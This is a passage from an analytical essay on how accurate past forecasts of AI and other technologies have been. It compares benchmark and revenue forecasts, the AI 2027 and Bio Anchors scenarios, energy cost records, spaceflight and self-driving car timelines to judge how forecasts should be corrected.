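Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. But she forecast revenue of about $17 billion, an underestimate almost as large as the median respondent's. She called this pattern the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate AI's real-world usefulness. She had registered her forecasts on 13 December, before o3, so knowledge of that model can't explain her high benchmark forecasts.

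Respondents to the survey also forecast OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act on their own would rise, and both did. The rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks also rose, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that a model could give much useful help to people without expert training.

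### Technology and politics in two scenarios

Survey questions need a number that someone can look up, so they leave out much of the politics and culture that scenarios include. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares the technical and political forecasts in two scenarios, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which Kokotajlo wrote, and *AI 2027* (2025), which he co-wrote.

Most of the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario came true. He expected language models to become chatbots, then to reason by writing notes to themselves, and then to act as agents. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5×10²⁵ calculations, which Nardo counts as correct. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI persuasion that shifted people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological zones, perhaps including one for Christians. The propaganda came on a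 smaller scale than he feared, and the split did not happen. He has said he was probably wrong about persuasion.

*AI 2027* made a similar political error. It forecast that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo concludes that extending a trend line works for AI capabilities but not for questions such as how the public will react to a serious accident.

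In every political miss on Nardo's list, Kokotajlo predicted a change that turned out smaller than he forecast or never came. The list can't show underpredictions very well, because it starts from claims the scenarios made, and a political change that nobody foresaw wouldn't be among them. Nardo thinks AI politics was dormant until mid-2026 and is now moving quickly, so such surprises may be common. The comparison also covers only one forecaster and his colleagues, whose technical skill was the reason people kept rereading his old scenario.

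Nardo describes the technical side of *AI 2027* as roughly on track, but the scenario's errors ran in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment by the scenario's writers, estimated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the forecast pace, though Todd has since cited a figure of 70–90%. The scenario was too fast on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, where it expected the score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best result was 74.5%. It was slightly too slow on revenue, since OpenAI's reached about $20 billion by the end of the year against a forecast of $18 billion. It was too fast on market value, since its leading company reached $500 billion in June and OpenAI did so in October.

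### What could explain the pattern?

One explanation is that AI has been moving unusually fast and green hydrogen unusually slowly, so forecasters who expect something in between will be too low on AI and too high on hydrogen. Another is the kind of quantity being forecast. Test scores can jump as soon as someone releases a better model, whereas costs, installed machines and public opinion depend on factories, customers and voters. The difference may also be chance, since it appears in only a handful of questions.

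The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament doesn't show whether the direction of forecasters' errors depended on the technology or on the kind of quantity they were forecasting. Its AI questions were about performance, while its climate questions were about a price and an amount in use. If the organisers had also asked about the record efficiency of a solar cell, or the number of firms paying for AI, we could separate the two explanations.

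The tournament also doesn't give strong evidence that the pattern was more than chance. If each of the six errors had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the probability of all four AI errors going one way and both climate errors going the other would be 1 in 32. But the AI errors were not independent, because better language models raised all three benchmark scores and probably helped with the olympiad too. If we treat AI as one event and climate technology as another, the chance of opposite signs is 1 in 2. The true figure lies somewhere between, and the institute highlighted these six results because they were striking.

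The Metaculus tournament is better evidence that the kind of quantity matters. It covers 69 questions, and Prieto's regression found a difference between benchmarks and each of the other categories that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In a second test, the contrast with economic indicators was less clear. Both tests also treat the questions as independent, even though the price of graphics chips affected several of them. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the evidence for a lasting bias is much stronger for benchmarks than for computing power.

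Technology alone can't explain that result. If AI had just moved faster than people expected, forecasts about it should have been too low on every measure, but the crowd's forecasts were too high on some. Respondents to the 2025 survey also erred in both directions, overestimating public concern about AI and underestimating revenue from it.

Revenue is also the main problem for the theory that people underestimate test scores and overestimate effects on the world. It is as much a real-world effect as any other on the list, yet the survey's respondents, Cotra, and the panel of experts and superforecasters that Todd scored all underestimated it, and *AI 2027* underestimated it slightly. These forecasts overlap in time and concern mostly the same few companies, so they amount to one large surprise, but it still counts against the theory.

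A narrower version of the theory might still be right. Revenue may follow capability more closely than other effects do, because a company can pay for AI as soon as the product is useful, without waiting for a new factory, a law or a change in public opinion. This is plausible, but nobody registered it as a prediction before the result was known. The economic indicators on Metaculus don't test it, because the value of a technology company's shares depends on much more than sales of AI.

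Another possible explanation is that forecasters underestimate whatever multiplies each year and overestimate whatever hardly moves. Some of that is true by definition, since quantities that grew more than expected tend to be ones that grew fast. Respondents to the 2025 survey also did not assume similar growth for everything. They expected public concern to grow by a larger multiple than revenue, but revenue grew more.

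The superforecasters' 2022 spending forecasts suggest that their caution about AI extended beyond test scores. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that they expected spending on AI training to grow by 6–11% a year, while Epoch AI used a range of 34–91%. At 11%, spending would take between six and seven years to double, and at 91% it would take about thirteen months. Epoch AI's range is also an estimate, so the gap shows a disagreement, not a measured error.

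The errors also depend on when the forecasts were made. The Metaculus crowd and the tournament's participants underestimated progress on benchmarks before or around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By the start of 2025, an enthusiastic group was close on several benchmarks and too high on one. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from asking different people. Moving every AI forecast for 2025 earlier would have improved the revenue forecast but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. That is a reason to correct forecasts of capability separately from forecasts of AI's spread and effects.

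More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and they are better suited to separating the explanations. They cover hydrogen costs and carbon capture again, along with American spending on computing research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If AI keeps beating forecasts of its abilities while its economic measures fall short of theirs, the kind of quantity will look like the better explanation. The technology will look like the better explanation if the economic measures also exceed their forecasts, as revenue has so far.

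## What is the case for relying on the deep-learning record?

The simplest argument for the deep-learning record is that its cases closely resemble the forecasts people now want to correct. A new forecast of a benchmark score concerns the same technology and the same kind of question as the forecasts of 2021 and 2022, and it often comes from the same groups. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress both in the 2022 tournament and in the panel that began in 2025. If today's AI forecasters tend to err in one direction, their own record is the best place to look for that tendency, and it can't be found in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of innovations.

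The weak point is the claim that the technology is the same. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) reproduces a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and couldn't do. It omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025. Between 2012 and 2019 the leading method was supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and economists came to describe AI as a machine for making predictions. Language models then made that description obsolete. "Deep learning" therefore covers several different technologies, and the next one may differ again.

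Erdil thinks these changes are the reason forecasts come out too slow. People picture future AI as present AI with better scores, so they leave out abilities that don't exist yet. In 2012, for example, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Extending their answers gave a wait of a century or longer. Leaving out new abilities makes a forecast too slow whatever technology comes next, which supports correcting forecasts towards faster progress. But Erdil also thinks extending past progress often works well for tasks AI can already do passably. If so, a forecast about a half-solved benchmark needs less correction than one about a skill AI lacks, and the same correction factor won't suit both.

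### A trend that forecasters discounted

AI progress has a known driver, growth in training computation, and forecasters have discounted it. That is a stronger argument than resemblance alone, which doesn't explain why their errors should continue. The rapid growth in training computation was public knowledge by 2018, yet the superforecasters of 2022 expected spending on training to grow only slowly. If people underestimate AI because they discount a steady trend, they should keep underestimating it until the trend ends or they take it into account.

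Other technologies with steady trends offer a test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, collected cost histories for 66 products, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they made the forecasts that someone could have made at the time by averaging the last five yearly changes and assuming that the average would continue:

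log cost in *t* years = log cost today + *t* × average yearly change.

This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with what happened. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias for forecasts of up to 11 years. Further ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the histories are long enough to test this.

So a rule that uses only the recent trend needs little correction for about a decade. Experts can draw on far more information, but their forecasts have sometimes been worse. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from models that extend past trends. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer to it. CMCC's *Recent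 technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* adds that the forecasts were made at most ten years ahead, and that in five of the six technologies the medians were too high because costs had fallen faster than forecast.

The energy experts made the same kind of error as the AI forecasters. But the models' forecasts had that error too, and there it can't have come from discounting the trend, because the models extend it. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. Wind power shows how large such a change can be. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* puts the learning rate for onshore wind, the percentage by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles, at 35–46% over five years. That is two to four times the long-term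 rate, and the paper calls the recent fall in costs a "historical anomaly". Forecasters can't count on such an anomaly happening again, so the part of their error that comes from discounting a trend is more likely to recur than the part that comes from a sudden acceleration.

Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, while the actual cost doubled or tripled. Energy experts were thus too pessimistic about solar panels and too optimistic about reactors, and in both cases they would probably have done better by taking the trend more seriously. The argument from a known driver therefore doesn't depend on experts being timid by nature, though social pressure may still play a part in their forecasts. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that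 experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast.

Many forecasters have also gone wrong by trusting a trend too much. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu scores predictions by well-known futurists and lists certainty about exponential growth among their common errors. Alvin Toffler described travel speeds rising from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 in 1958 and 18,000 in orbit, and invited readers to extend the trend. Luu notes that Toffler often chose trends that were about to stop. Patrick Dixon was roughly right about the falling price of phone lines but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Luu scored futurists of this kind at 10% or lower.

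Farmer and Lafond respond by attaching ranges to the trend that reflect its uncertainty. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is five times that of a one-year forecast. The price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year, but they still gave a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Even these ranges may be somewhat too narrow for a trend chosen today, because Farmer and Lafond picked their 53 technologies by looking at each full history, and nobody forecasting at the time could have known which costs would keep falling.

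Forecasters can know what drives a technology's progress and still be unsure when it will reach a given level. In *The structure of technological learning* (2026), cost projections for equipment that makes hydrogen by splitting water differ materially between several defensible models, even when all of them use the same learning rate. In AI, it is also becoming harder to observe the driver, training computation. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of their training computation and a time horizon measured by METR. None of the closed systems released in 2026 had an estimate of training computation.

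The known driver is still the best reason to expect the next error to be in the same direction as the last ones, but only for forecasters who discount the trend. It is not enough to estimate how large the correction should be. Forecasters who extend the trend have already used this evidence, so they would count it twice if they also multiplied their result by a factor below 1.

### Are modern forecasts better founded?

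The deep-learning record can also be scored more precisely. Much of it consists of numerical forecasts with dates and probabilities, so a scorer can calculate how far off each one was and whether the result fell outside the forecaster's range. A scorer can do little more than count hits among the mostly undated predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. However, the longer record also contains hundreds of dated forecasts, and most of the precise AI forecasts look only a few years ahead.

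Precise numbers can also mislead if the measure changes. METR has revised its time-horizon test, and Costa compared the old and new versions on seven systems that had taken both. When a time horizon doubles on the old version, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, though with only seven systems the true factor could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. A forecast made on the old scale and scored on the new one could therefore look too slow even if AI had improved exactly as expected.

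Karnofsky makes the bolder claim that the forecasts themselves have improved. The science-fiction writers made casual predictions with no probabilities and little reasoning. Recent work on AI includes surveys of hundreds of researchers and reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours, and many of the forecasters have trained themselves to state probabilities accurately. He guesses that forecasts made with moderate effort deserve much more trust than those made with almost none.

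Luu disputes both halves of the comparison. Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up the accuracy of the older forecasts. For Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, Karnofsky relied on percentages that pooled votes from many raters, who each chose which predictions to rate. About 12% of those votes were "true", but averaging the votes for each prediction leaves only 3 of the 105 as true. Luu also argues that the probabilities in modern forecasts help only if they come from an understanding of the subject, and that adding them to a weak model makes it look rigorous without making it accurate.

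Luu's main target was Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy. Bio Anchors used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It then estimated when someone could afford that computation. Karnofsky summarised its forecast as a 50% chance by about 2055 and 80% by 2100. Luu pointed out that the 2100 figure depends heavily on how much computer hardware improves. It falls to 34% if hardware stops improving, and rises only to 88% if computation becomes free and unlimited. Luu considered the report's estimate of future hardware a guess by people without deep knowledge of the field.

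Luu was right that careful work with stated probabilities can still be badly wrong, though the guess about hardware hasn't been the problem so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander, calls the premises "impressively correct" but the conclusion twenty years too late. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions quotes Alexander's explanation that the forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, far faster than the model assumed. Six years of good hardware forecasts don't settle how much improvement is possible by 2100, which was what worried Luu.

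If Bio Anchors put the date twenty years too late, the wait from 2020 was 15 years instead of 35, which gives a correction factor of 0.43. This factor measures a change of opinion, because it compares an old forecast with newer ones rather than with an actual arrival.

The exchange gives less support to an earlier date than either side's rhetoric might suggest. If modern forecasts were well founded, they would need little correction in either direction. Karnofsky's claim is a reason not to apply the futurists' errors to today's researchers, but it isn't a reason to move the researchers' dates earlier. Luu's percentages don't show whether predictions tend to be too early or too late, because they count only hits and misses. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* notes in a footnote that a 1960 prediction for 2010 that came true in 2011 is "wrong" in a very different way from a 1960 prediction for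 1965 that still hasn't come true.

### How many separate surprises?

The most serious objection to the deep-learning record is that its errors share causes. One better language model can beat the forecasts for a dozen benchmarks in the same week. If the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information about the average error as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

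independent forecasts. With 30 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Even at a correlation of 0.2, it is between four and five. Thirty misses in one direction look overwhelming, but two fair coins land the same way up half the time.

Technology forecasters have faced this problem before. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies. Two of the best known are Moore's law, under which costs fall steadily over time, and Wright's law, under which they fall as the total number of units produced grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) shows that the two rules usually err in the same direction by a similar amount. So when costs fall faster than both rules predicted, a forecaster should count the two errors as one surprise.

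Costa's audit shows that evidence on AI progress can be concentrated in a few sources, so a long list of results may contain little independent information. Of the 71 quantitative findings in its sample, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates an effective number of sources by dividing 1 by the sum of the sources' squared shares. The findings come from 16 sources, but they are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large ones. Costa audited measurements of AI, not forecasts, and chose the sample by hand, so 1.85 is not the number of independent surprises in the deep-learning record.

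There have been roughly three big surprises: the language models of 2022, the reasoning models that began to appear in late 2024, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone the same way one time in four. Even that figure makes the record look stronger than it is, because sudden jumps attract more attention than slow years. This objection weakens the evidence for the direction of the correction. It also makes the size of the correction unreliable, because the average error depends on which surprise happened to affect the most questions.

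The best reply is that a shared cause of forecast errors is a problem only if it is temporary. The jump in graphics-chip prices after the pandemic made many forecasts of computing power wrong at once, but it is little help in judging the next forecast. Growth in training computation may also have made many forecasts wrong at once, and it is still going on. A forecaster who expects it to continue, and who thinks others still give it too little weight, has a reason to move their forecasts earlier, however few independent cases there are. That reason depends on the growth continuing, and counting more benchmarks won't settle whether it will.

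### Benchmarks as targets

AI companies train their systems to do well on prominent benchmarks, and benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, so progress on these tests may be faster than progress in general. This is a weak objection to correcting a forecast about the next prominent benchmark, because companies will aim at that one too, but a strong objection to using the same correction for robotics, government policy or the use of AI at work. The Metaculus tournament showed that even the direction of the correction is uncertain outside benchmarks.

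The record of energy costs has the same limitation. Quartz reports that solar and wind power became cheaper faster than experts expected, while the adoption of renewable energy lagged. A forecaster who used the cost record to move an adoption forecast earlier would have made that forecast worse.

Two replies to this objection are available, but neither fully answers it. The first is that forecasters also underestimated AI on the Millennium problems, which nobody chose because AI was likely to solve them. But mathematics is an unusually good target for training because mathematicians can check proofs. The second is that AI revenue also beat most forecasts, and nobody designed revenue as a test. But that revenue comes mainly from a few companies during one boom.

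### Choosing the class after the results

People began to treat the deep-learning record as a reference class largely because forecasts of deep learning's progress had been so wrong. Anyone who searches past forecasts for a run of similar errors will find one, and its average will exaggerate the errors to come. The growth in training computation independently supports the start date, but the class may still have become popular because of its results.

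A fair test of whether forecasters underestimate AI progress uses only forecasts they made after that pattern was well known. Steinhardt publicised the first large misses in 2022. Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel again underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, which supports correcting forecasts from broad panels of experts upward. But the enthusiasts who answered the 2025 survey were close on several benchmarks. The objection that the reference class was chosen in hindsight therefore applies mainly to the size of the correction, which shouldn't be based on the largest errors from 2021 and 2022.

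### Have forecasters already adjusted?

Correcting a forecast for past errors will overshoot if the forecasters have already adjusted for those errors. Wind experts adjusted after their 2015 forecasts proved too cautious. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that experts in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier survey had predicted. Applying the 2015 error to the 2020 forecasts would have corrected the same mistake twice. But forecasters don't always adjust. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many cost projections for solar panels and batteries remained too pessimistic years after the pattern had become obvious.

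AI forecasters show the same mixture. In 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast dates much earlier, while the panel's members have barely changed their longer-term forecasts. Some of those who took the lesson most seriously went too far. The AI Futures Project concedes that its scenario *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025. The scenario came out before METR released a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The project estimates that the speed-up didn't reach the expected level until late 2025.

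Farmer and Lafond's model suggests how long a surprise should influence later forecasts. They found that when a cost falls faster than expected in one year, it tends to beat the trend the next year as well, by between a quarter and two-thirds of the first surprise. A forecaster using the model would therefore start from the new, lower cost, allow for a smaller extra drop in the following year, and then return to the ordinary trend. Nobody has shown that AI benchmarks follow the same pattern, but it gives some reason to question whether a big miss in 2022 justifies moving every later forecast.

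The model also helps in judging the size of AI's surprises. Technologies that improve faster have larger yearly surprises, roughly in proportion to their speed. Transistor costs fell five times as fast as solar panel costs on a logarithmic scale. A typical yearly surprise equaled about half a year of progress for transistors and a year and a half for solar panels. In a field moving as fast as AI, forecasters can miss a score by a wide margin without being far wrong about when AI will reach it.

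If a forecaster has already adjusted for past errors, their forecast usually needs a smaller correction, though it may need one in the opposite direction if they overreacted. The forecast itself gives some evidence of whether they adjusted. If it assumes much slower growth than in recent years without giving a reason, it probably still contains the old error. A forecast that extends the recent rate probably doesn't, but it could be wrong if the trend ends.

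## What is the case for relying on the longer technology record?

A forecaster who extends AI's recent growth needs some idea of how likely that growth is to stop. The deep-learning record can't provide one, because it covers only the current boom, which hasn't ended. The longer record includes technologies whose rapid progress did end, and others that worked in demonstrations decades before many people used them.

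### How fast progress ends

Human spaceflight went from the first person in orbit in 1961 to a Moon landing in 1969. Someone forecasting in 1970 from those years alone would have had no example of a slowdown. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes what followed in a yearly review of his own forecasts, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). The last Apollo crew flew to the Moon in December 1972, and nobody went beyond low Earth orbit in the next 53 years. Eight people reached orbit in 2020 and 28 in each of 2024 and 2025, well below the numbers of the 1990s. In 2019 the US government planned to put people back on the Moon in 2024. By January 2026 the official date had slipped to 2027, and Brooks did not believe the new date either.

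Other parts of the industry did not stall. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket flew 46 times in its first eight years and 536 times in the next eight, mostly without people aboard. Brooks admits he didn't foresee this. Progress can therefore stop on one measure and speed up on a related one decades later.

Spaceflight may also be a poor guide to AI, because one government paid for the Moon landings and lost interest after winning the race, whereas AI has many competing funders and growing revenue. But AI progress also depends on rising spending, and training computation can't keep doubling every six months indefinitely. The comparison shows that a boom can end while the technology still works, but we can't use it to predict when the AI boom will end.

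A forecaster could estimate the risk of a stall by applying the formula used for years of AI research without success to years without a stall. There were 14 between 2012 and 2026. Under Laplace's rule, which starts from a 50% chance of a stall in the first year, the chance of one in the next ten years is 10 ÷ (14 + 10 + 1), or 40%. If the starting chance is 1%, the answer is 8%. Fourteen years without a stall are consistent with both starting chances, so the deep-learning record can't show which is more accurate. A count of how other booms ended would help. The closest thing to such a count is Farmer and Lafond's collection of cost histories, in which forecasts that extended the trend were unbiased for 11 years and predicted slightly too much progress after that.

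Even the 40% figure may not change a forecast's median date. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the current pace and only a stall could delay it. It then has a 60% chance of arriving on time, so the median stays at ten years. Under Laplace's rule, the median moves only for milestones more than 15 years away. For nearer ones, the risk of a stall mainly adds to the chance of a very long wait.

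### More cases and more kinds of delay

The long technology record also contains more independent evidence. The deep-learning record has perhaps three separate surprises, all within about five years. A single event is much less likely to have pushed a century of forecasts about housing, medicine, rockets and telephones in the same direction than to have done so for the deep-learning forecasts. As an illustration, if the average correlation between 30 forecasts were 0.05 instead of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about twelve independent forecasts instead of two. The long record also has clusters, since all of Mullins's forecasts came from 16 documents, but 16 documents from four decades are still a broader base than three surprises.

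A broad class also includes delays that no forecaster would think to list. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would take place more than once a week sometime between 2022 and 2026. At the end of 2025 this still looked barely possible, because Blue Origin had flown seven times that year and was aiming for weekly flights. Then a new head of NASA welcomed competition for the contract to land astronauts on the Moon, and Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to concentrate on that. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer of 2026, Brooks comments that outside events usually delay new technologies, although a war sometimes speeds them up.

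No forecaster in 2018 would have listed a change of NASA administrator as a risk. But equally odd events delayed past projects, and their completion dates already include those delays. This is Kahneman and Tversky's original argument for using past cases, and it is strongest when the reference class is large.

But a large class mixes technologies that have little in common. A new rocket needs a launch site, while a company can release a better language model to all its users on the same day. An average over both, like the success rate for Kahn and Wiener's whole list, is a poor description of either technology. The direction of forecasters' errors is also less certain than the record's reputation suggests, because the events that did happen came earlier than forecast about as often as later.

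A forecaster who wants to keep the breadth of the longer record could select past cases by the kind of delay they faced, whatever the technology. The history of housing is of little use in forecasting a benchmark score, but it is more useful in forecasting whether robots will care for old people at home, because that also depends on buildings, safety rules and customers.

### Between a working system and its use

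Much of the public interest in AI forecasts concerns jobs, medicine and economic growth, which depend on diffusion, the spread of a working technology into use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and people's decisions to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they call this the median outcome but give no probabilities. They expect a large effect, since they regard electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

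According to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. To see how this affects a correction, suppose a forecaster expects a new drug to take four years to discover and eight to test.

| | Discovery (years) | Testing (years) | Total (years) | Correction factor |
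|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| AI halves discovery time | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.83 |
| AI halves discovery time, and testing takes half as long again | 2 | 12 | 14 | 1.17 |

In the second row, AI takes half the forecast time, but patients get the drug only a sixth sooner. In the third row, they get it later than forecast even though AI is early. Halving the whole 12 years because AI forecasts have been too slow would be wrong in both cases.

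Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such delays as fixed, and they ask whether drug testing could become faster, for example by replacing some trials with computer simulations. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

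In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026, Brooks gives rough durations for the stages. New ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, was known to every computer science student within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use, as it did with domestic electricity and container shipping.

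A reader asked whether generative AI might shorten these cycles. Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. The warning is fair, but it doesn't answer the question, because Brooks chose the examples by hand and did not measure whether the delays have changed. Some early evidence points towards faster diffusion. AI revenue and the use of AI at work have both grown faster than most forecasters expected. Neither trend shows how soon AI will change employment or economic growth, but someone forecasting slow diffusion in 2025 should have expected less revenue and less use at work.

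*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Those predictions are about what AI can do, so their failure does little to weaken the argument about adoption. But it suggests that people who expect slow adoption may also expect slow progress in AI's abilities, even though the delays that slow adoption in hospitals and courts don't apply there.

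Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than the other specialists did, possibly because they started from base rates. Anyone who would base all AI forecasts on the longer record has to explain this result. But nobody recorded which base rates the superforecasters used, or compared those who relied on old technologies with those who didn't. AI's recent growth is also a base rate, and forecasters who simply extended it would often have done better. So the result doesn't prove that relying on the longer record caused their error, although predicting even later dates for the benchmarks would have made their forecasts worse.

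### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best evidence that overprediction continued in the deep-learning era. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about them that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, some seven years earlier, and by Brooks's count none had come true. Someone who promised in 2017 that driverless cars would arrive in 2021 expected a wait of four years. If the cars still hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the wait was already more than twice that long, so the correction factor is above 2.

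The count depends on what "self-driving" means. In 2017 it usually meant a car that would drive its owner anywhere, or at least throughout a large area, without human help. The services that arrived are taxis that work in limited areas and can get guidance from remote staff. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. It later admitted that staff had intervened a few per cent of the time. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

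By the end of 2024 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had a San Francisco service that felt to passengers much like an ordinary taxi. If that counts, a promise for 2021 was about three years late, but if remote help disqualifies the service, the promise is still unmet. The executives were too optimistic on either definition, but how much to correct their forecasts depends greatly on which one is used. Brooks had first seen a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, 37 years before the San Francisco service.

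Waymo has since grown quickly, giving 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. By late October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, as Hong reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. But the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Some of that loss came from the division's other businesses.

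California publishes the most detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In September 2026 Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state, 50% more than a year earlier. However, its total for the quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, and its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides, or about once every 200 miles. Brooks had reported a belief that cars needed human advice every few miles. The two figures may not be comparable, since California's might leave out advice given to moving cars.

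Remote help can also become a bottleneck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to thousands of dark traffic lights and sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked junctions across the city.

Freeways remain a problem. Waymo stopped using them in May 2026 after several safety incidents and started again at the end of July. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's vehicle regulator banned Waymo from its freeways in November as "an imminent hazard to public safety", after the company's cars had entered construction zones. Waymo said it had "temporarily restricted freeway operations", according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026), and the restriction applied in every city, not only in California.

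Kapoor and colleagues cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, as an example of institutions holding back a useful technology. Hubbard's figures show some improvement in safety, with reported collisions falling from 291 to 201 in a quarter while the cars drove 18% more miles. But public resistance doesn't explain the whole delay, because the cars still make mistakes at roadworks, and companies spent years after 2017 on technical problems their executives had expected to solve sooner.

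The main lesson for AI forecasts concerns tasks where rare failures matter. A system that solves 90% of a benchmark's problems gets a high score, but a self-driving car that handles 90% of junctions can't drive a taxi route. Forecasts about physical work or medical decisions face the same difficulty, while forecasts about the best score on a mathematics test mostly don't.

### Do companies forecast early because it pays?

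A company looking for investors has a reason to say that its product is nearly ready. Brooks argues that promoters use such promises to manipulate capital markets, and gives many examples. In October 2025 the head of Tesla announced that its robotaxi service in Austin would grow from 30 vehicles to 500 by the end of the year. A month later the target was to double the fleet to 60. In 2022 the investment-data firm PitchBook predicted that electric air taxis would bring in $1.5 billion of revenue worldwide in 2025, but according to Brooks they brought in none.

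These examples show that some companies expected technologies sooner than they arrived, but not that money was the reason. Brooks cites no study comparing forecasts by people with and without a stake in a technology, and he collected the executives' promises to illustrate hype. An engineer with nothing to sell can also underestimate a hard problem. Brooks has a stake too, since he runs a company that makes warehouse robots and often criticises the humanoid robots that other companies are developing.

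Companies also differ a good deal. Waymo has raised billions of dollars, yet Brooks credits it with a record of keeping its promises. In late 2025 it said it would add five American cities the next year, and by October 2026 it had added more. Its February target of over 20 new cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo, looked much harder to meet. Some founders of humanoid robot companies told an industry meeting in 2025 that people expected too much of their machines. Yildirim reported in *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'* (2026) that Uber's chief executive wants robotaxis to spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, to avoid a public backlash.

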